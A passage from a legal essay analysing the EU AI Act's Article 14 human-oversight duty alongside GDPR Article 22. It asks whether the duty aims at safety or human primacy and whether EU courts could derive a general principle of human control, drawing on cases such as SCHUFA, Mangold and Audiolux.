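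The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and they wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law validly authorizes this kind of scoring.

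The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score itself counts as a decision because of this finding. The same software might therefore fall outside Article 22 if lenders regularly departed from its scores.

Complying with either the AI Act or the GDPR does not guarantee compliance with the other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that a company can meet its human oversight duties under the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. On the paper's reading of SCHUFA, a decision is automated if the automated result was decisive in practice, even if the responsible person had the power to decide otherwise. The AI Act's duties, by contrast, concern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer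 organizes its oversight.

Suppose the supermarket's recruiter has training, time, an override and a stop button, but still takes the top twenty names nearly every time. The ranking itself may then be the decision, and the supermarket may have a problem under the GDPR. Conversely, a recruiter who reads every CV and treats the score as one consideration among several is not making a solely automated decision. But if the tool gives them no way to spot anomalies or stop it, the provider has probably breached Article 14.

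Laux and Ruschemeier do think the two rules have a similar goal, which is to keep people from facing automated decisions without the possibility of human intervention. They also cite an opinion in which the EU's data protection bodies wrote that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could ensure respect for Article 22. This is probably the best support for the objection outside the text of Article 14. Still, two rules can share a goal and control different things. Speed limits and crash barriers both reduce road deaths, but a driver can obey every speed limit on a road without barriers.

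### The Uber fine

A much bigger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) uses the decision to explain what real human review looks like, but the decision settles less about human review than the article's title suggests.

According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software tracked driving behavior and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022 and automatically deactivated drivers' accounts. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. A French human rights association had complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European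 establishment in the Netherlands.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority treated the deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". On that finding, the authority did not need to decide how much human involvement is enough. Hennis proposes that a reviewer should be able to see why the system flagged this person and have the authority, time and standing to reach a different result. This is sensible, but it is Hennis's own test. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

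The fine covers about four years of deactivations, so it might seem that Article 22 works at the level of the system after all. But the large number of decisions does not change what the rule requires. Uber could meet the prohibition by having a person genuinely review each deactivation, even if nobody at the company could pause the fraud detector. The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI for decisions about ending work relationships, so a similar system might one day come under Article 14 as well, and then someone would have to be able to pause it. (A simple cutoff for low ratings may not count as AI at all.)

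Article 22 may still change. The Commission proposed to weaken it in another part of its Digital Omnibus package, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states drops the change. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that opposed the proposal.

### AI agents and rules set in advance

Oversight of single decisions is harder to apply to AI agents, because it is often unclear what counts as one decision. An agent plans, uses tools and takes many small steps towards a goal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imagined research group head whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and turning down requests. There is little point in having the agent if she has to approve every step, but if she only reviews overall patterns from time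 to time, she may not find a problem until it has caused harm.

In one version of the example, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she would not have found it by reviewing the refusals one by one.

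Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it she states what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle what to do, such as her commitment to her students, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. Afterwards she compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues would combine training, restrictions inside the agent and restrictions around it, such as a sandbox or limits on its network access, to make the agent follow the agenda.

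Article 14 would apply to such an arrangement only if the agent were high-risk, so suppose the supermarket replaces its ranking tool with an agent that reads applications, emails applicants with follow-up questions and books interviews. Baum and colleagues consider their approach "prima facie compatible" with Article 14 and match its features to the abilities in paragraph 4. The agent's record, which can be inspected, helps the overseer understand and monitor the agent. An agenda that sets out reasons makes the outputs easier to interpret. The revisable agenda, the external restrictions and the triggers for handing matters back help the overseer override and stop the agent.

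The match is weakest where Article 14 comes closest to controlling single decisions. A rule the recruiter wrote on Monday does not by itself let them disregard what the agent does on Wednesday "in any particular situation". The triggers help, but only in circumstances somebody anticipated, whereas a human can choose when to use an override. An agent with an excellent agenda but no manual override would therefore probably fail to meet paragraph 4, unless the provider could show that an override would be inappropriate or disproportionate. A stop button is easier to add, but defining a safe state takes some thought if, for example, the agent has invited twelve people to interviews and not yet told the store manager.

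This fits Baum and colleagues' account, which presents anticipatory oversight as a complement to live intervention. A more awkward gap is that they match no part of anticipatory oversight to the requirement on automation bias. Someone who wrote the agenda may trust the agent too much because it follows their own rules. Baum and colleagues do discuss a related danger, that written agendas and regular inspections could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control.

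Anticipatory oversight can still be part of a system that meets Article 14, alongside a manual override, a stop button and some protection against automation bias. But Baum and colleagues think that current agents do not meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for the effective oversight of high-risk agents, companies should put off deploying such agents until they meet those conditions.

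It is also unclear how their account fits the Act's division of labor between providers and deployers. Writing the agenda seems to be the deployer's job under Article 26, but Baum and colleagues leave open whether doing so could count as a substantial modification, which would turn the deployer into a provider. Their analysis of responsibility assumes a single person in charge and does not yet extend to institutions, which most deployers of high-risk systems will be. The Act narrows this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to natural persons, but the supermarket's recruiter would still be working with an agenda that their employer had largely dictated.

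Despite these problems, the proposal counts against the objection. In the form of oversight it describes, the human mostly controls the conditions under which the system acts. This oversight can still satisfy much of Article 14.

### One system in one deployment

Article 14 is best understood as requiring system-level control, meaning control of one AI system in one deployment. This includes some control over single decisions, because a person in charge of a system can override a single output.

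Oversight is limited to one deployment because the Act has the deployer choose the overseers, and their authority covers only the deployer's own use of the system. When the recruiter pauses the ranking tool, it stops ranking applicants for this supermarket chain, while a rival chain can keep using the same product. The provider's design duty covers every copy it sells, but Article 14 only requires that each deployer's overseers be able to stop the system they oversee, not that there be a way to stop all copies at once.

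The objection as stated therefore fails because its premise is wrong. Even if the premise were right, the objection would prove less than it seems to. A rule about single decisions can be extended to all important decisions that AI makes, in every sector, but extending it to something other than decisions requires further argument.

Article 14 requires human oversight of each high-risk AI system. Legislators could extend that duty to all AI systems, which would create a general requirement of system-level control. This would not amount to collective control, because each overseer could still stop only their own organization's system. Article 14 is a better starting point than the objection allows for arguing that humanity must keep control of AI, but the step from one system to AI as a whole still needs a separate argument.

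## Whether the duty aims at safety or at human primacy

Article 14 gives people control over whole systems but does not establish why legislators wanted them to have it. If the only reason was that overseers prevent harm, the duty is a precedent for other dangerous AI that human oversight would make safer. If the reason was human primacy, the principle that humans should keep the final say even where AI would decide better, the precedent is much broader. That principle applies to harmless systems as much as to dangerous ones, so the restriction to high-risk systems would be little more than a choice about where to start.

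Both reasons appear in the texts that led to the Act, and the balance between them shifted over five years.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the 2021 proposal

In 2019 a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set out four ethical principles, beginning with respect for human autonomy, and seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. The experts wrote that oversight helps to ensure that an AI system "does not undermine human autonomy or causes other adverse effects".

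That sentence mentions autonomy first, but it also mentions harm. The experts also allowed a trade-off, in which a system that people can oversee less needs more testing and stricter governance. This trade-off makes more sense if oversight is one of several ways to keep a system safe than if it is meant to secure human primacy, because more thorough testing doesn't give anyone the final say over a system.

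The experts' guidelines described a "human-in-command" approach, in which people can decide when and how to use a system "in any particular situation", or not to use it at all. Article 14, which is binding, repeats the phrase "in any particular situation" in its provision on overrides. The override power is therefore probably based partly on a document about autonomy, although Article 14 states a different purpose for it.

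Parliament went further in October 2020. It cannot formally propose EU laws, so it asked the Commission to propose a regulation on the ethics of AI. The request passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, and its principles included "human-controlled" AI (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020).

The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) contains the text that the Legal Affairs Committee sent to that vote. Some of it reads as a call for human primacy. The committee wanted any new law to guarantee that AI is there "to serve people and not replace or decide for them". It also attached a draft regulation, and one recital says that decisions made or informed by AI should remain subject to "meaningful human review, judgment, intervention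 and control". Taken literally, the recital covers automatic loan approvals as well as prison sentences.

The articles of the draft regulation were narrower. High-risk technologies had to guarantee "full human oversight at any time", and people had to be able to regain full control "when needed", including by altering or halting the technology. The committee's article on AI in general required respect for human dignity, autonomy and safety but did not mention control.

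An earlier draft by the Parliament committee, quoted in Statewatch's *European Parliament*, was broader and said that all AI should "allow the retrieval of human control at any time". By October, before the Commission had proposed anything, the committee had limited this sentence to high-risk technologies and replaced "at any time" with "when needed".

"When needed" seems to have meant mainly when something goes wrong. For example, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, the adopted proposals said that people should disable a system's self-learning and restore full human control if using a function would seriously breach ethical principles and could be dangerous. A system that worked well and broke no rules would not trigger this.

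Parliament's committee came closest to arguing for pure human primacy when it discussed weapons. In guidelines from December 2020, summarized in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, its members accepted lethal autonomous weapons only under human control, because "it must be humans that decide between life and death". That reason would apply even if a machine chose targets as accurately as a soldier. But the AI Act excludes military systems, so Article 14 does not cover the setting where legislators argued most clearly for a human's final say.

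In its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission wrote in a recital that the law would protect ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament", and it kept the power to halt a system in the form of a stop button. However, the stated aim of oversight was now "preventing or minimising the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", and did not include autonomy. Overseers were to address in particular the risks that remained despite the Act's other requirements, such as good design, accurate data and proper testing.

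### Article 4a

Parliament tried to restore the broader principle by adding a new Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", in its amendments to the proposal, published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024). It adopted the amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

Under Article 4a, everyone with duties under the Act "shall make their best efforts" to follow six principles when developing or using AI systems or foundation models (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models). The first, human agency and oversight, meant that people should develop and use AI systems as tools that serve people, respect human dignity and personal autonomy, and function "in a way that can be appropriately controlled and overseen by humans".

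This would have been a general rule of system-level control, since it would have applied to each AI system, whatever its risk. It would not have secured collective control, because a company could have made its best efforts to keep its own chatbot controllable while society became unable to do without chatbots.

The second paragraph of Article 4a removed much of the first one's force. For high-risk systems, companies would comply with the principles by meeting the ordinary requirements, including Article 14. For AI systems in general, they could apply the principles through a few existing provisions, technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". It is hard to see how a company that "shall" make its best efforts has no obligation to do so. Perhaps Parliament wanted a principle to guide people without exposing them to fines.

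The third paragraph could have mattered more in practice. The Commission would have had to include the principles in its requests for technical standards, and the standards bodies would have had to treat them as "outcome-based objectives" in standards for high-risk systems. Standards determine much of what a duty like Article 14 requires of engineers, so this might have brought autonomy into product design.

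The proposed Article 4a did not survive the negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states. The Act's current Article 4a is a different provision, which the European Union added in 2026 and which allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* lists the contents of the Act's opening chapter as amended, which do not include a general principle of human oversight.

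Only recital 27 remains, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*. It attributes the definition of human agency and oversight to the 2019 expert group, but the wording is almost exactly that of Parliament's Article 4a. The main change is that the recital says AI systems "are" developed and used as a tool that serves people, where Parliament had written "shall be". The recital describes the principles as "non-binding". It says people should apply them to AI models "when possible" and use them as a basis for codes of conduct, and it encourages companies and standards bodies to consider them when writing voluntary standards.

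Parliament had proposed other changes relevant to the purpose of oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the final wording of the general recitals.

| Subject | Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human autonomy | A recital stating that AI "should not substitute human autonomy" | Recital 6 calls AI "a tool for people" but omits this sentence |
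| Delegation to machines | A recital on "new potential risks that may arise by delegating control to AI systems" | The recital defining AI systems has no such sentence |
| Aim of oversight, Article 14(2) | Adds risks to the environment and a reference to solely automated decisions | Health, safety and fundamental rights only |
| How well an overseer must understand the system | "Sufficiently" (the Commission had proposed "fully") | "Properly" |
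| Stop button | Not required if human interference increases the risks or would harm performance | Required without this exception, but "as appropriate and proportionate" |

The last row complicates any account in which Parliament alone defended human primacy. The same amendments that would have made human control a principle for all AI would also have let a provider leave out the stop button if using it made the system perform worse. That exception puts results ahead of human control, so its removal is some evidence that the duty aims at human primacy.

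The word "tool" in the sentence that survived in recital 6 suggests human primacy, but the aim stated in the same sentence makes that reading less clear. AI should serve people "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". If patients do better when a doctor doesn't intervene in a diagnostic system's decisions, that aim is a reason not to intervene.

### Did legislators refuse the principle or keep it in the background?

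This history suggests that legislators considered a general duty of human control and rejected it. Article 4a was only a best-efforts clause that created no new obligations, yet the negotiators removed it, so they are unlikely to have thought that Article 14 already implied a binding duty for all AI. The Act also expressly addresses systems that are not high-risk in Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct under which companies can choose to apply requirements such as Article 14 to those systems.

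Legislators may instead have kept the principle and moved it to the recitals. Since Article 4a added no obligations, a negotiator could have seen it as a statement of values that belonged in a recital. Recital 27 keeps Article 4a's definition of human oversight, and under recital 7 the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. Those guidelines link oversight to autonomy, so autonomy remains part of the background to Article 14.

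Parliament and the Council did not explain the deletion in the Act, and they negotiated largely behind closed doors. Still, the first inference is right about the duty, because it would be strange for legislators to delete a weaker general rule, call its content "non-binding", and then impose a binding one in the same law. The second is probably right about the principle, which legislators kept and repeated with approval. A campaigner can fairly cite recital 27 as evidence that the EU endorses human control of AI in general, but not as evidence that EU law requires it. This does not settle how much weight a court would give to the drafting history.

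### Other reasons to want an overseer

The stated aim of Article 14 is broad enough to include several reasons for oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that legal scholars often describe human oversight as a way to preserve autonomy, meaning self-determination, but that the Act does not expressly make this its objective. They identify three other reasons and connect each to fairness.

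The simplest reason for human oversight is that people can correct errors and bias. When software analyzes airline passenger data to find potential criminals, it produces only probabilities, so police officers review the results before deciding whom to investigate. This is a safety reason, and it holds to the extent that the officers improve the results. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may lack time or knowledge, or rely too much on the system.

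Another reason to require human oversight is accountability. A doctor who confirms an AI diagnosis can answer for it if it harms the patient, whereas a machine cannot pay compensation or fear punishment. This argument doesn't depend on the doctor being more accurate than the machine, which brings it closer to primacy. But the law can also secure accountability without a human override, by making a hospital or software company liable for harm from a fully automatic system. Article 14 also creates no personal duties for the overseer. Oversight does add a person close to the decision who can be asked to justify it and could have changed it.

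Corrêa and colleagues' last reason is empathy. They give the example of a teacher who notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to the student, and learns that they have a learning disability or are caring for their siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange support, while a system that applied one standard to everybody would penalize the student.

This example combines two reasons for involving a person. The teacher learns something the software lacked, but a better system might have gathered the same information and granted the same extension. If that would be just as good for the student, the teacher's empathy was a means of avoiding a wrong decision. If something would still be missing because no person had understood the student's situation, human involvement matters in itself, and the argument is about primacy. Article 14 does not require the overseer to meet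 the people a system affects, so it supports this second reason only weakly.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. Their reasons include its division of oversight duties between providers and deployers and its lack of rules on oversight within organizations. This criticism concerns how well the duty works, but it is also some evidence of the duty's purpose, because legislators who mainly wanted accountability or empathy would probably have written more about who answers to the affected person and who listens to them.

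Drawing on democratic theory, Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that policymakers should expect overseers to fail, because they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies limit terms of office, spread decisions across several people and let courts review the results because they do not assume that officials are wise or honest. Laux proposes similar principles for human oversight, including periodic mandates, collective decisions and transparency.

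This argument justifies human oversight without assuming that humans are better than machines. A city can want both an auditor and a treasurer without believing that auditors are cleverer, because each can catch the other's mistakes. The closest example in Article 14 is the two-person check on biometric matches. But the argument does not support human primacy, because someone who distrusts both the overseer and the AI would not want the overseer to have the final say, and would probably want someone to review the overrides.

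### The case for a right to a human decision

The best case for primacy starts from the person affected by the decision. Suppose a court sends someone to prison on the recommendation of a system that is more consistent than any judge. The prisoner may accept that the sentence is correct and still object that no human considered what they had done and took responsibility for punishing them. A judge can feel ashamed of a harsh sentence, can show mercy, and knows what it is to lose a year of one's life. On this view, people who hold serious power over others owe them a decision by someone who can answer for it as a fellow human being.

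In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas similarly argues that AI ethics should be concerned with how people reach decisions as well as how good the outcomes are. A jury trial would lose something if software produced the same verdicts, and so would an election if a very accurate poll replaced it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq is skeptical of such a right because human decision-makers can also be opaque and biased. He suggests that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Someone who has waited two years for an overworked official to reject their asylum claim after a short interview may not feel they benefited much from having a human decide. The argument for a human decision is strongest where the decision expresses a judgment about a person, as in sentencing, and weak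 for an airbag or an insulin pump, because people mostly want the device to work.

Human primacy could enter Article 14 through the words "fundamental rights", because Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity. If having a machine decide a person's fate violates their dignity, a fully automatic decision is itself one of the risks that oversight must prevent, even when the decision is correct. Legislators would then have included a form of human primacy in the aim of Article 14 without naming it.

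The argument from dignity is the most promising legal route to a primacy reading, but the rest of EU law makes it difficult. Article 22 of the GDPR permits some solely automated decisions, and Article 14 usually allows the human to monitor the system without approving each decision. If automated decisions violated dignity in themselves, both rules would authorize violations. The narrower claim that some decisions are too serious to leave to a machine is more plausible. But it would justify a right for the affected person in those cases, whereas Article 14 requires tools for the overseer and gives the affected person no right to demand their use.

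### An illustration with an overseer who makes things worse

An invented example shows how the two purposes can conflict. An AI system decides 100 cases and gets 3 wrong. An overseer reviews them all, corrects 1 error and misses the other 2. The overseer also reverses 4 correct decisions out of distrust. The 2 missed errors and the 4 new ones make 6, so human oversight has doubled the number of errors.

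Under a risk rule, whose only aim is to reduce harm, this override is a problem to fix. The provider could train overseers better, show them which outputs are least certain, or require a second opinion before a reversal takes effect. If none of this worked, reducing harm would favor removing individual overrides and leaving the overseer to monitor the system and stop it if necessary.

A risk rule can, however, give more weight to worse errors. If the one corrected error would have put an innocent person in jail, and the four new ones each delay a parking permit by a week, the overseer has reduced the total harm. The override is worth keeping on risk grounds if the error it prevents is more than four times as bad as each error it causes.

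A primacy rule keeps the override even if all the errors are equally serious. Its supporters can still care about the 3 extra errors, and would presumably want the same training and second opinions. They differ from supporters of a risk rule only if those measures fail, in which case they accept the extra errors in order to keep a human in charge.

The aim stated in Article 14(2) fits the risk rule. A provider whose tests produced these numbers would have found that its oversight measure creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which Article 9 requires it to address. The overseer's powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider some room to restrict reversals. Nothing in Article 14 requires anyone to accept worse outcomes so that a person can make the final decision.

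### The reply from paragraph 1

If legislators cared only about harm, one might expect them to exempt a provider that proved its system was safer without human oversight. Article 14(1) has no such exemption. It requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system effectively, however well the system works. A provider whose system errs in 1 case out of 10,000 must still make it overseeable, even if every overseer it has tested made the results worse. High accuracy alone does not qualify the system for the exemption in Article 6(3).

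A law-firm article, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, defends roughly this view. Its author points out that AI systems already exceed human abilities in some processes, so it is doubtful that people can oversee them properly. Because legislators required human oversight despite these doubts, the author argues that they chose "vesting primacy in humans". The author also accepts that real oversight may slow many AI systems down or even halt them.

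But the article's explanation for this choice is largely about risk. The author argues that only humans can understand a system's broader context and identify its dangers, so they must keep their agency if they want to avoid harm. Because this argument depends on humans being better at noticing danger, it would lose much of its force if AI systems became better at it. A true principle of human primacy would still apply in that case.

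Similarly, *In Principle* rightly rejects the reading that deployers' duties in Article 26 apply only if they decide to have human oversight at all. The paper notes that the Act never explicitly says deployers must exercise oversight, which leaves room for that reading.

The author rejects it by relying on recital 66, under which the requirements are "necessary to effectively mitigate the risks for health, safety and fundamental rights". The author defends the primacy reading but turns to safety here, where a binding duty is at stake.

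Paragraph 1 also makes sense as a safety rule. Legislators often make a rule stricter than its purpose requires in some cases, because exceptions are hard to police. A driver must stop at a red light even on an empty road, but this doesn't mean the law values stopping for its own sake. Similarly, a provider that says its system errs in only 3 cases out of 100 may have tested it on the wrong people, or may be exaggerating. If that figure exempted the system from oversight, there might be nobody able to discover that it was false.

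An error rate can also change after the sale, for example when an employer starts to recruit in another country. Suppose the overseer in the illustration always catches a third of the system's errors and wrongly reverses 4 in every 97 sound outputs. The table shows what happens as the system's error rate rises.

| System's errors in 100 cases | Errors corrected | Sound outputs wrongly reversed | Errors after oversight |
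| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.6 |

The same mediocre overseer does harm when the system is good, makes no difference when it errs about 11 times in 100, and helps when it is bad. Someone who cares only about preventing harm therefore has a reason to insist that every high-risk system be open to human oversight, while hoping that overseers of good systems rarely intervene. Article 14 allows both, because it requires that overseers be able to override the system but does not specify how often they should.

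Within the high-risk class, then, a cautious safety rule and a primacy rule can require nearly the same product. They differ over which systems to cover. The Act exempts most AI because it is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a supporter of human primacy has no obvious reason to accept that exemption. The 2026 amendment is stronger evidence that the duty aims at safety. The safety laws that can take the place of requirements such as Article 14 only have to protect health, safety or fundamental rights equally well, and they do not have to preserve a human's final say. A product could therefore in principle lose some of its human oversight without losing anything the amendment protects.

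Article 14 is therefore best read as a safety rule, written strictly because legislators did not want to rely on providers' assurances. People who want to extend it to other AI can use its reasoning if they show that the AI threatens comparable harm and that human control would reduce that harm. They may be able to show this for a good deal of AI outside the current high-risk list. But if they argue that humans should stay in charge even of AI that decides better than humans do, they will find support mostly in the Act's recitals and will need to make the case for human primacy on other grounds.

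## Whether courts could derive a general principle from Article 14

The Court of Justice could recognize a general principle of human control even though the negotiators left that idea in the recitals. Anyone seeking such a ruling has to show that human control resembles the principles the Court has accepted more than those it has rejected.

### What a general principle can do

The Court uses general principles to interpret and supplement legislation, and also as direct sources of rights and obligations, according to Tridimas in *The General Principles of Law*. Established principles include proportionality, legal certainty, equal treatment and the rights of the defence, such as a person's right to be heard before an authority decides against them. Tridimas writes that the Court draws them from the member states' constitutional traditions "through a creative process". Article 6 of the Treaty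 on European Union, which de Vries quotes in a paper on economic freedoms and fundamental rights, confirms part of this practice. It makes general principles of the fundamental rights in the European Convention on Human Rights and in the constitutional traditions common to the member states.

These principles rank above ordinary EU legislation. If human control were one of them, a rejected visa applicant could ask the courts to strike down an EU law that let software refuse visas with no person involved at any stage. National courts would also have to set aside national laws that conflicted with the principle, but only in matters that EU law covers. The principle would probably not apply to a member state's use of AI in its own army.

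### Mangold and age discrimination

The most helpful case for supporters of a human control principle concerns a German employment contract. In June 2003 a lawyer named Rüdiger Helm hired Werner Mangold, who was 56, for eight months. German law generally limited fixed-term contracts without an objective reason to two years, but it lifted that limit for workers aged 52 or over. Mangold argued that this was age discrimination. An EU directive of 2000 prohibited age discrimination at work, but Germany had until December 2006 to implement it.

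In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 22 November 2005* (2005), usually called Mangold, the Court of Justice avoided the directive's deadline mainly by finding the prohibition outside the directive. It held that the directive only set up a framework for combating discrimination. The principle came from international instruments and the constitutional traditions common to the member states, so it did not depend on the directive's timetable. The Munich court therefore had to set aside the German rule, even though both parties were private individuals.

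Germany objected that the dispute was contrived, because Helm had publicly argued that the German rule was unlawful, which was also Mangold's position. The judges took the case anyway because the contract was real and the parties had carried it out. A campaign group could presumably arrange a test case on human control in a similar way.

The Court confirmed Mangold in 2010, in a case brought by Seda Kücükdeveci. Her employer had dismissed her after ten years, and German law ignored the years she had worked before turning 25, which cut her notice period from four months to one. According to Equinet's *Recent cases in the Court of Justice* (2010), the Court said that the directive "gives specific expression" to the principle but does not itself lay it down. As Schiek (2010) explains, the German court had also asked whether employers who legitimately expected national law to be valid should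 be protected. The Court of Justice still required national judges to set the German rule aside.

Under the reasoning in Mangold, nobody can, strictly speaking, derive a general principle from Article 14. The article could at most express a principle that already exists elsewhere, and supporters of a general requirement of human control would have to find it in that other source. If they did, the principle could bind people before Article 14's own duties apply, which will be in December 2027 at the earliest.

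The evidence in Mangold was thin, so it is unclear how much support courts would have to find. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2010 that only two of the fifteen national constitutions of the time had a specific ban on age discrimination. It still let Mangold stand, because it did not think the EU judges had exceeded their powers seriously enough to justify defying them.

*Kucukdeveci Mangold Revisited* (de Mol, 2010) counts the member states among the critics, along with several of the Court's own advocates general, who advise the judges before they decide. It also cites "Stop the European Court of Justice", an article co-written by Roman Herzog, a former German president. In 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court refused to apply the age principle in a dispute between private parties, although the Court of Justice had just told it to.

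Mangold helps supporters by showing that the Court can build a general principle on modest national support, but judges who remember the reaction to the ruling may be reluctant to do so again.

### Why shareholders did not get a principle

In 2009, between those two rulings, the Court rejected an argument very close to the one from Article 14. The case, Audiolux, arose from a swap of shares in the broadcaster RTL Group. According to *Arrêt « Audiolux »* (Corbisier, 2010), the Belgian holding company GBL exchanged its 30% stake in RTL for about 25% of the German media group Bertelsmann. Bertelsmann, which already held 37% of RTL, ended up with 67%.

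Audiolux and other small shareholders asked for an equivalent deal, such as Bertelsmann shares at GBL's exchange rate or €270 a share in cash. No Luxembourg statute gave them a right to either, so they relied on a general principle that shareholders must receive equal treatment. They pointed to EU company laws that already required it in particular situations, for example when a company raises new capital.

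The Court of Justice held that a few specific legislative provisions do not establish a general principle, especially where they cover well-defined situations. *General Principles of EU Corporate and Insolvency Law* (Mucciarelli, 2021) quotes the Court's finding that shareholder equality lacks the "general, comprehensive character" that general principles naturally have.

In *Schlußanträge des Generalanwalts*, Verica Trstenjak (2009), the advocate general in the case, had given the judges further reasons to reject such a principle. According to Corbisier's summary, she compared national and international law and found that shareholder equality was confined to company law and lacked constitutional rank. A 2004 directive had meanwhile introduced a duty to make an offer to small shareholders after a takeover. In her view, a general principle with the same content would have backdated that directive,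 which legislators clearly had not intended. She also thought that if legislators had to define precise obligations, there was no principle that could work without legislation.

Mucciarelli finds Audiolux hard to reconcile with Mangold, where the Court did apply a rule before legislation required it. He suggests that the cases differ because Mangold was an employee and Audiolux a shareholder. Shareholders have a financial stake that they can spread over several companies, while employees put their skills and much of their personality into one job. If so, this supports a general principle of human control, because people denied a job or a visa by software are in a position more like Mangold's than Audiolux's.

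In *NCC Construction Danmark A/S v Skatteministeriet* (2009), decided two weeks after Audiolux, the Court of Justice made the distinction clearer. A Danish building company wanted to deduct all the VAT on its overheads and relied on "fiscal neutrality", roughly the principle of equal treatment applied to VAT. The Court replied that equal treatment has constitutional status, whereas fiscal neutrality "requires legislation to be drafted and enacted", so legislators could limit it through detailed rules. An idea can therefore reflect a constitutional principle and still depend on legislation for its content, as human oversight may well do.

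### Precaution beyond the environment

In one precedent, Artegodan (T-74/00 and related cases, 2002), a rule from a single field grew into a general principle. Drug companies challenged a Commission decision that took certain appetite suppressants off the market. The case depended partly on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a possible danger before science has confirmed it. The Treaty mentioned this principle only in connection with environmental policy.

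The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, held that the principle was broader. Other Treaty articles required the EU to ensure a high level of health and consumer protection and to consider the environment in all its policies. The court concluded that these articles together made precaution a general principle that covers public health, safety and the environment in everything the EU does. The companies still won, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 because the Commission had lacked the power to withdraw the drugs, so it did not need to rule on precaution.

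Supporters of human control could try the same method and collect rules on human involvement from several fields. But the judges in Artegodan combined Treaty articles, which already had constitutional rank. The rules on human involvement are nearly all in ordinary legislation, and Audiolux suggests that collecting more of those does little to establish a general principle.

### Rules that already require a person

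EU and national law contain quite a few such rules, including Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for police and prosecutors, similarly prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law can authorize exceptions, but it must at least let the person obtain human intervention.

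The Court of Justice has gone furthest in a case about airline passengers, Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19, 2022). Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger data to a national police unit, whose software compares it with databases and with criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly and required an official to review each match individually before the unit passes it on. It had good reason to require this, since reviews in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software had been matched wrongly.

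The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention. They reasoned that such systems might make the officials' review pointless, because nobody could tell why the program had picked out a passenger. The passenger might then be unable to challenge the result in court. This part of the ruling goes beyond the review of individual matches and restricts which systems the police may use.

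Corrêa and colleagues rightly cite this judgment and SCHUFA as rulings that link human intervention to fair decisions, but the Court did not announce a principle of human control in either case. The passenger data directive already required human review, and the judges interpreted it strictly in light of rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and an effective remedy. Courts have little need to derive an unwritten principle when they can reach this result from written rights.

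The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 lets workers demand an explanation of automated decisions and request a review of the important ones. The platform must answer a review request within two weeks.

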